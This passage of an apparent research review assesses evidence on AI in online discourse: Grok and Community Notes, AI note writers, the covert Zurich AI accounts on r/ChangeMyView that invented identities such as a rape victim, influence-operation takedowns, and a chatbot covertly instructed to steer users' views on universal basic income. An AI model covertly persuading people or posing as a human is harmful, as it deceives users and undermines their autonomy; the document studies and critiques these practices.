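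Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users asked Grok for something only once. This figure may overstate how casual the use is, because the data are a sample of Grok's replies. If the sample contained one in ten replies, a person who asked five times and appeared in the sample would have an 80% chance of appearing only once.

Grok may also affect Community Notes, X's other correction system. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But the two systems mostly cover different posts, since only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a displayed note.

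According to the publication Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the trend over the previous three months. Anything else that changed on X that spring could also have caused the drop. Bobek and colleagues found that a request to Grok did not predict whether a post would later attract a correction. Grok could still affect Community Notes, because volunteers who see it answering questions across X may lose interest in writing notes on any post.

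### An AI writer of Community Notes

X also lets outsiders build AI systems that write Community Notes, and it labels those notes as AI-written. Researchers can therefore test an AI fact-checker on the platform without a special agreement. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. In all, 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings.

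| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Rated helpful, so eligible for display | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Rated helpful, counting only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The AI notes were displayed less often than the human notes, but they were also written later. X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and under X's scoring formula, a note's score starts near zero and can move further away as ratings accumulate. A good note with 20 ratings can therefore score lower than an equally good note with 50.

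Li and Bakker tried to remove this handicap by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had slightly higher helpfulness scores on average (0.21 against 0.18). A larger share of them was also rated helpful (bottom row of the table), but that difference could be due to chance. This comparison is also flawed because people may judge one note after learning the facts from another, and nobody knows which they read first.

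The researchers also compared individual ratings, scoring "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The paper concludes that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum, but the evidence for right-leaning raters is weak, which matters because the system requires agreement between the two sides.

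The adjusted comparisons are better evidence of how well the AI writes, but the unadjusted 13.1% is more useful for estimating the AI's effect on X's readers, because readers see only the notes that X displays under its actual rules.

AI already writes a noticeable share of the notes readers see. A Tow Center analysis, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, identified eight AI accounts that together wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator found that AI writers' share of helpful notes rose from about 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January.

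None of this shows what readers believed, because the raters judged only whether a note was helpful. Researchers could measure beliefs by using a browser extension to hide notes from a random half of participants, as Agarwal and Sen hid AI summaries, and later asking everyone about the claims in the posts.

### Writing tools

A platform's writing tool can affect everyone who reads the posts it helps people write. If researchers gave the tool to a random half of the users in a discussion and it made the whole discussion duller, both halves would suffer, and comparing them would show no effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole groups.

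Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on social media*, tested four AI tools with 680 Americans on a simulated platform. They put people into groups of five, and each group had three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of the four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or suggestions for starting a conversation.

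All four tools made comments longer. With the chatbot, comments averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. But no tool improved readers' experience overall, and all four led to more dislikes. People in groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters rated others' comments as less informative and lower in quality. Only about 25 groups used each tool, and people in the same group influence each other, so these results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent participants.

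Møller and colleagues tested a tool that suggested replies in agreeing, neutral and disagreeing versions. People chose the agreeing ones 48.6% of the time and the disagreeing ones 21.4%. By making agreement easier, such a tool could make a group look more united than it is. To test this, researchers would need to compare these choices with what people write without suggestions. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

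AI writing tools can also change what people say. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked several families of language models to edit posts on contested topics. The edits tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism, for example. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) notes that this happened even when the models were told to preserve the original meaning.

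The team also audited X's "Explain this post" button, which shows readers an explanation by Grok. Grok's explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, and the team traced this to specific design choices.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of how opinions spread through a network to estimate how slanted posts affect opinion. They did not measure belief change on a platform or in a survey. In such models, small edits can add up because people read slanted posts, shift their views slightly, and then write posts that the tool slants again.

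A simple invented version shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose the tool shifts every post by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their own original view and the posts they read, with a weight of w on the posts. Once opinions settle, the average shift S must satisfy S = w × (S + 2), because people read posts that contain both the accumulated shift and the new slant. Solving for S gives:

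average shift = 2 × w ÷ (1 − w)

Opinion shifts by 0.5 points if people put a weight of 0.2 on what they read, by 2 points if the weight is 0.5, and by 8 points if it is 0.8. If the tool edits only a quarter of posts, each shift is a quarter as large. The same measured slant can therefore have a negligible effect or a large one, depending on the weight, which an audit of the tool can't reveal.

Researchers could estimate the effect directly by giving some online communities a slanted tool, others a neutral one and others none, and surveying members before and after. Each community would count as a single unit, so the study would need many communities. It would also raise an ethical problem, because the researchers would be deliberately slanting real discussions. A simulated platform like the one Møller and colleagues built would avoid that problem, but the three ten-minute discussions in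 their study leave little time for small shifts to accumulate.

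## Measuring AI accounts that pose as people

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Posters publicly award a "delta" (∆) to replies that make them reconsider or modify their opinion.

The unpublished draft *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the experiment. The researchers' software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. "Community-aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had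 earned deltas.

For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes. The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
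| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The draft concludes that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

### Comparing AI replies with human ones

The researchers randomised only which kind of AI reply a post got, not whether it got one, so the comparison with human replies is observational.

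The human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16 attempts. In the draft, the researchers partly address this by comparing the AI with individual users. The personalised replies did better than 98% of experienced commenters who had each earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers also credited a human reply with any delta awarded later in the discussion it started, which favours the humans. They report that the AI's lead remained after they adjusted for how quickly it replied.

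Replies to the same post also compete for deltas. Suppose 100 posts each attract 20 human replies, and half the posters award one delta. The human success rate is 50 out of 2,000, or 2.5%, even though half the posters changed their minds. Now suppose an AI replies to all 100 posts, makes the obvious objection before anyone else, and receives 18 of those 50 deltas. Its success rate is 18%, but still only 50 posters changed their minds.

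A better experiment would randomly choose which posts get an AI reply and count how many posters in each group award a delta to anyone. The difference between the groups would measure how many minds the AI changed that other users would not have.

The comparisons between the AI versions are more trustworthy because posts were randomly assigned to them. Personalising the replies made no clear difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 1.2-point gap has a confidence interval from roughly −7 to +10 points. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information also added very little. The community-aligned replies did worse than the generic ones, but they also came from a different mix of models, so their style may not be the reason.

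### What a delta measures

A delta is a public acknowledgement that posters award even for small changes of view. In a discussion reproduced in the draft, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects gave a delta to a reply that raised factors they had overlooked. That person may still have supported the policy. The researchers did not privately ask posters what they believed before or after, or check again weeks later. Counting deltas also leaves out readers who changed their minds without posting.

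People on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, and the forum expects them to reward good ones. An 18% success rate there is weak evidence of how often persuasion would succeed on a forum where people want to win the argument.

It is also unclear whether the AI comments earned deltas through their arguments or through the invented identities and experiences in them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement in 93% of the comments, far more than earlier studies had found in human comments, but the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post.

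### Deleted posts, removed accounts and other bots

The researchers discarded 55% of the posts the AI had replied to. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, and they were spread evenly across the three versions, the success rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. These would still be above the human rate of 2.7%, so the discarded posts alone can't explain the AI's lead. They could distort the comparison between versions if one version's replies led more posters to delete their posts.

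Reddit also removed 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025). If a comment disappeared before the poster read it, counting it as a failure would make the AI look less persuasive than it was.

Alpert and Adams suggest that the AI may have been persuading other AI. To produce the gap between AI and human replies, bots would have to favor AI-written replies when awarding deltas. Only 2.7% of human replies earned a delta, so at most 2.7% can have gone to bots that rewarded every reply, which is too few to explain the results. Bots may have favored the AI replies, because a language model had picked each one as the most persuasive of 16, and a bot built on a similar model might have made the same choice. But nobody has shown that many of the posters were bots. La Cava and colleagues found few AI-written comments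 in most of the large Reddit forums they studied, though their strict threshold would have missed many.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers argued that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, and that telling forum users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

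The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that nobody had consented, that the software had profiled users, and that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values-based" arguments approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission. According to Alpert and Adams, the researchers falsely told the models in their prompts that the users had given informed consent.

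Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the university called the risks minimal and opposed suppressing the results. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands.

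The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, so the reanalysis that the draft's figures need will probably never happen.

The researchers were right that people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. This is a reason to hide some details from participants until the end, but it is a much weaker reason to recruit them without their knowledge, and it does not justify inventing a rape. Replies without fake biographies would have been less harmful and would have made the deltas easier to interpret.

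AI comments can also harm people who never read them. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

### Studies that people agree to

Researchers can obtain consent without revealing the AI at first, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their expert persuasion study. In a forum study, researchers could recruit members for several months of research on online discussion, tell them that some details will be withheld until the end, and randomly choose whose posts get AI replies. Private surveys before and after would measure changes in belief better than deltas do. At the end, the researchers would explain everything and let participants withdraw their data.

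This design has its own drawbacks. Volunteers may be more trusting than other members, or more alert to tricks. Members who hadn't agreed to take part would also read the AI's replies, so the researchers would need permission from the moderators and the platform too.

OpenAI avoided testing on live users by using a downloaded copy of the forum and asking recruited testers to judge the arguments. This method deceives nobody, but it measures only how persuasive an argument seems. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI's tests of its o1 model for the same weakness.

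Another option is to label the account. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an openly AI-run account that fact-checked YouTube videos in the comments. YouTube removed many of its early comments, probably as spam, and one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Other comments started debates. But a study with a labeled account measures how people respond to an open AI account rather than one posing as a person. Researchers also can't tell how much the label put people off unless they randomly vary it.

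The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) calls for public disclosure of experiments by companies as well as scientists. The coalition suspects that companies are running many similar experiments with even less oversight.

### Takedown reports and audience counts

Researchers use the term "influence operations" for efforts to sway public debate that rely at least partly on covert activity. The people behind them don't run randomised experiments or publish their results, so much of what outsiders know comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes accounts it has banned.

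An AI company can see an operator's prompts but doesn't have the social platform's data on the posts and their audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated uses of its models. OpenAI's investigators can then search social media for the text their model produced and record the accounts' followers and the posts' views and replies.

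These counts are easy to misread. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) discusses the widely reported figure of 126 million Facebook users who could have seen posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency between 2015 and 2017. The figure shows that the operation was big, but not how often each person encountered the posts or whether anyone believed them. Fake accounts can also inflate likes and shares.

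Even a visible response can be hard to interpret. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston from about 5,500 miles away. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Whether this succeeded depends on what the agency wanted, which outsiders don't know.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo's solution is to track how far an operation spreads beyond the community where it started. Researchers can observe this while an operation is still running and use it to compare very different campaigns.

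| Category | How far the operation has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets attacking Polish protesters that died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | A pro-Chinese spam network on three platforms that got reactions only from its own accounts |
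| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false story on a fake Iranian-run website that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The hack and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led the party's chair to resign |

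OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) applies the scale to an operation that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's website published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. People very likely based in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, and told it to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian.

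Investigators place an operation on the scale by counting the platforms it used, then checking whether its material reached real people in new communities. This operation posted on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, which rules out Category One. Most posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI saw some signs of a genuine audience and placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

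Follower counts alone wouldn't justify that rating. Some followers may be fake, and the real ones may all belong to the community the channels started in. Posts by users unconnected to the operation who shared the material with new audiences would be stronger evidence. Without such posts, the operation would belong in Category Two.

Finally, investigators would look for news coverage, endorsements and official reactions. OpenAI's report describes none. The website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, but listing them doesn't count as celebrity amplification unless they promoted the site.

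By contrast, OpenAI rated the China-linked "Tech and Tariffs" campaign as Category One, with activity on one platform and no sign of breakout. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a related cluster of accounts that criticised the construction of data centres in the US. OpenAI also found no evidence of meaningful breakout for these accounts.

Nimmo notes that the scale measures only potential impact. A politician can repeat an operation's message and have everyone reject it, and an article exposing a campaign can raise the campaign's category by spreading its claims. The scale also doesn't capture persuasion that happens without a message spreading. The Zurich accounts posted almost entirely in one forum, which would put them in Category One, but they may have persuaded many of the people they replied to.

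AI makes this gap more important, because one operator can now hold thousands of separate conversations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses a commercial operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which clients paid for fake personas to promote their political messages. Anthropic said such operations should be measured by relationship building and community integration as well as viral spread. The paper proposes a framework that covers all three, along with individual conversations between people and AI. Investigators could have counted how many different people replied to each Zurich account and how often they came back.

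### Operations that nobody detects

Takedown reports cover only the operations that somebody caught. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, notes that data from social media companies has largely shaped what is known about influence operations, so the record reflects what those companies look for and choose to release. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents four covert influence operations as case studies. A rise in the number of such case studies from one report to the next could mean more operations, better detection or a longer report.

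The operations that companies catch may also be unusually clumsy. The Burke Institute's website called a German government the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that no German or English speaker would choose. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and investigators catch 60% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. They would then catch 48 clumsy operations and two skilled ones, so skilled operations would make up 4% of known cases but 20% of all operations. The bias could also go the other way, since operations with large audiences attract more attention from investigators.

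Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators often use several platforms and sometimes several AI models. If they run an open model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of their prompts. But one careless user can reveal much more of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports pointed to a much wider set of covert operations.

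The Zurich experiment was a rare, unplanned test of detection, because the researchers knew which accounts were theirs. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) and told Research Live that it had identified most of them before anyone disclosed the study. With so few accounts, the true detection rate for accounts like these could be between about 45% and 76%.

The researchers also reported that no user had suggested their comments were AI-written, and took this as a sign that AI accounts can blend in. But users who were suspicious during the experiment may have kept quiet because of the forum's Rule 3. The moderators had to explain that this rule did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under their announcement.

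### From posts published to posts seen

The best study of how a covert campaign affected its audience covers a campaign that predates AI-written posts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. YouGov asked them about policies and candidates in April and again just before the vote, then asked how they had voted.

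The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed. They used Twitter's list of accounts run by foreign governments to find the Russian posts. Most of these reached the participants through retweets by ordinary users, so counting only the Russian accounts' followers would have missed most of the exposure.

One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents had an average of about four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the Russian campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

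Even these figures overstate what people saw. The paper's totals work out to an average of roughly 140 Russian posts a day in the feed of each of the 15 most exposed people, and few people would read them all. Eady and colleagues call this "potential exposure" because they could reconstruct what was available in each feed but not what appeared on the screen.

They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's policy views or votes. The estimated change in voting was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him. For policy views and ideology, the data ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 SD for all but one of 18 outcomes. Most of the estimates were near zero, but the data don't rule out an effect almost as large as the 0.25 SD shift that a one-sided AI summary produced in the mock-search experiment.

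The result is observational. Comparing each person's answers over time controls for fixed differences between people, but something else could have changed the views of the most exposed users during the campaign. The study also depends on Twitter's list, so it treats any Russian accounts that Twitter missed as ordinary users. It covers only Twitter posts, leaving out other platforms and the hacked emails.

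An influence operation can spread widely without a detectable effect on opinion. Nimmo puts the Internet Research Agency in Category Six for 2016, and Twitter counted 288 million views of the agency's posts in ten weeks. Yet Eady and colleagues could not detect any change in opinion among the people whose feeds contained those posts. The view count also overstates how many people saw the posts, because one person can view hundreds of them.

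Researchers could repeat the study with AI-run accounts, but they would need to record what people see as they see it. In 2016 researchers could reasonably reconstruct a feed from the accounts someone followed, but X's algorithm now adds posts from many others. A browser extension like the one Gauthier and colleagues used could save the posts on the screen, and researchers could match them to fake accounts once a company identifies those accounts. If researchers start recording only after the takedown report, the platform may already have deleted the posts.

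## Testing a persuasive chatbot in weeks of ordinary use

Outside researchers can't rewrite the instructions of ChatGPT or Claude for half of its users, so Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and paid people to use it. For eight weeks in 2026, some had a version that quietly argued about universal basic income (UBI), regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, as in a standard survey experiment. The study therefore measures both covert persuasion in everyday use and overt persuasion in a survey, using the same sample, topic and questions.

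### The chatbot and its users

The chatbot offered much of what a commercial one does, including web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could ask that chatbot to write a "handoff document" describing their preferences, so that the new one would know them from the start.

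The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them (fewer than one in 1,000) completed the first survey and signed up. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for using the chatbot on tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it before it tried to persuade anyone about UBI. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This fits with *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which people found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it over repeated sessions.

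On 4 August the researchers sorted 3,160 active users into 158 blocks of 20 people with similar views on UBI, trust in the chatbot and habits of use. In each block, nine people drawn at random got the covert chatbot (1,422 in total), seven got the ordinary one (1,106), and four got the ordinary one followed by the overt conversation (632). Blocking prevents an unlucky draw from putting most of UBI's supporters in the same group.

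### Why universal basic income

American politicians seldom discuss UBI, so many people have no settled view of it and should be fairly easy to persuade. It also relates to jobs, taxes, automation and household budgets, which gives a chatbot many chances to bring it up. On this platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5% were about everyday money or work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote UBI. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

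All this favours the chatbot, so a small effect is more informative. If covert argument shifts opinion only a little on UBI, it would probably shift it even less on abortion.

### The covert instruction

The covert chatbot argued against whatever view each person had held before. It opposed UBI with 903 people and supported it with 519, because most participants were in favour at the start. (Neutral people got a side at random.)

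The chatbot was instructed to bring up UBI only in conversations that already touched on subjects such as work, money or public benefits. It could then mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation. Before the user saw a reply, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked any insertion, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

The researchers had difficulty getting the chatbot to raise UBI equally often when arguing for and against it. In tests on real opening messages, the first draft of the prompt led it to raise UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it but only 2 of 40 when arguing against it. The researchers then used a program that repeatedly revised the prompt based on test results. In 100 new test conversations, the final version led the chatbot to raise UBI 30% of the time when arguing for it and 23% when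 arguing against it. The gap widened again in live use. In the first week, 29% of the people assigned arguments for UBI came across the topic, compared with 16% of those assigned arguments against it.

### How often the topic came up

Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in this group to come across UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had.

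They then added two features to the platform for all three groups. The daily news digest led with an economics story, and a week later the home page began suggesting economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across UBI, which the researchers estimate would have taken another 11 weeks without the new features. The 60% figure therefore applies to a product whose owner steers people towards the subject. The earlier figure of one-third is a better guide to five weeks without steering, though participants were still paid to talk to the chatbot.

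UBI came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but the chatbot did not always argue its assigned side in them. When it opposed UBI, it often listed the policy's benefits before expressing some doubt. A classifier identified an average of 1.2 conversations per person in which the chatbot did argue its assigned side, and 44% of the group had at least one. Among people who answered the final survey, who tended to be more active users, the covert instruction raised the share with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points.

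### The two effects

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI, chatted with a chatbot inside the questionnaire, and answered the questions again. The chatbot argued about UBI with the overt group and talked about autumn with everyone else.

The researchers estimated the covert effect by comparing the covert group's answers before this chat with those of the other two groups combined, since those two groups had used the same ordinary chatbot until then. They estimated the overt effect by comparing the overt group's answers after the chat with the control group's. Positive numbers in the table mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued for, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

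| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three UBI questions (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant (p = 0.025) because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for movement towards the side the chatbot argued. That test is reasonable for a chatbot instructed to push in one direction, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 0.07 SD. The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote could easily be chance.

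Still, the experiment was precise enough to rule out a covert effect close in size to the overt one. The researchers had up to six earlier answers about UBI from each person. Adjusting for these answers and other traits made the uncertainty interval roughly half as wide as it would have been with a simple comparison of averages. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

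The participants also answered one UBI question in each of seven weekly surveys during the treatment. The researchers detected no effect in any week and found no sign of one growing over time.

### The complier effect

The covert effect of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so dividing it by the 51-point difference in the share reached gives the complier effect:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The published estimate is 0.068, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. If the covert effect were small only because the argument reached too few people, the people it reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD, like the overt group. The covert group as a whole would then have moved by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the observed effect.

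The overt effect was roughly ten times the covert effect. About a factor of two arises because the covert argument never reached some people, and about a factor of five because it had a weaker effect on those it did reach. Velez and colleagues emphasize how rarely persuasive conversations arise, but by this calculation rarity explains less of the gap than the weaker effect does. Their emphasis makes more sense if a "persuasive conversation" means a sustained discussion of UBI, because the covert instruction allowed only a passing remark.

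The division assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through the conversations the classifier counted. But some people saw only hedged mentions of UBI, which the classifier left out. If those mentions changed anyone's mind, the calculation counts the change as part of the effect on compliers. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) shows the problem in a simulation where only 15% of people were compliers. Giving everyone else an effect of 0.20 biased the complier estimate by more than 0.20.

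The risk is smaller here because the compliers made up about half of the group. If the other 49% moved by 0.02 SD, the complier effect would be (0.034 − 0.49 × 0.02) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.05 SD instead of 0.07. For the effect to reach 0.36 SD, the people who did not receive the argument would need to have moved about 0.3 SD in the opposite direction, which is hard to believe.

The calculation also assumes that the covert instruction never prevented anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This assumption is easy to accept because fewer than 1% of the people with the ordinary chatbot had a conversation with such an argument.

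Neither assumption makes 0.07 SD the effect of a single mention, because the researchers counted a person as reached whether they had one persuasive conversation or ten. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) warns that treating a many-dose treatment as "yes" or "no" can give a misleading estimate of the effect per dose. People in the covert group who had any persuasive conversations averaged about 2.7 (1.21 ÷ 0.44), so the complier effect is roughly the effect of that many brief arguments.

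### Why the argument did so little to the people it reached

In the covert chats, the sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chats. In the experiment with elite debaters, the AI also became less persuasive when the researchers shortened and delayed its replies. But Velez and colleagues did not vary length on its own. An overt chat also keeps the person's attention on UBI throughout, while a covert remark might come at the end of advice about a car loan.

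The covert argument's effect also had more time to fade. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks before. To see how much this mattered, the researchers looked at the 24% of people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD and the complier effect was 0.14 SD, the latter about two-fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers included openings from the previous seven days, the complier effect fell to 0.087 SD.

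The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from other users. However, the covert instruction did not change how many openings people created (about 18 each with or without it), so this comparison is less suspect than most comparisons of groups formed after random assignment.

The researchers had registered a second survey, planned for four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. This leaves a real gap in the study, because the survey would have shown how much of the larger overt effect lasted. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the overt effect would fall to about 0.14 SD, only twice the covert chatbot's complier effect. Time could therefore account for much of the fivefold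 difference between the two effects.

Unpersuasive models can't explain the field experiment's result. Before the launch, the researchers tested both models in a survey experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific. One conversation about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Chen and colleagues had also found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those they compared. However, only 28% of participants in the field experiment ever switched to the Claude option.

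Some of the weakness may come from the side the chatbot had to argue. Covert argument moved opponents of UBI towards it by 0.057 SD and supporters away from it by only 0.022 SD. Supporters heard fewer covert arguments than opponents did, and the arguments they heard were more hesitant. They were not harder to persuade, since the overt conversations moved them by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD.

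### Did more openings produce more persuasion?

The researchers also checked whether people who gave the chatbot more openings changed their minds more. To measure openings, they replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the covert instruction switched on and recorded how often the model raised UBI. Counting openings during the treatment would have mixed the effect of the argument with the effects of other events in people's lives, such as losing a job.

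The third of people with the most predicted openings did have more persuasive conversations during the treatment, averaging 1.87 compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the persuasive effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings. A rise of one standard deviation in the prediction changed the effect by −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

The test was too weak to show that more conversations did not bring more persuasion, although Velez and colleagues interpret the result that way. If every persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the average effect of 0.034 SD, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. The result is evidence against a much larger effect per conversation, because the thirds would have differed by about 0.4 SD if each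 additional conversation had been as powerful as the overt one.

### A hidden instruction on a topic people were paid to discuss

In the weeks before the UBI experiment, the researchers ran a separate test on social media and mental health. They randomly gave each of the 4,423 people who had signed up either a chatbot that secretly defended social media or one that secretly gave a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss the subject.

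The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 SD in favour of social media (0.10 to 0.24), about five times the covert effect on UBI. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change was in beliefs about harm. For example, people became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

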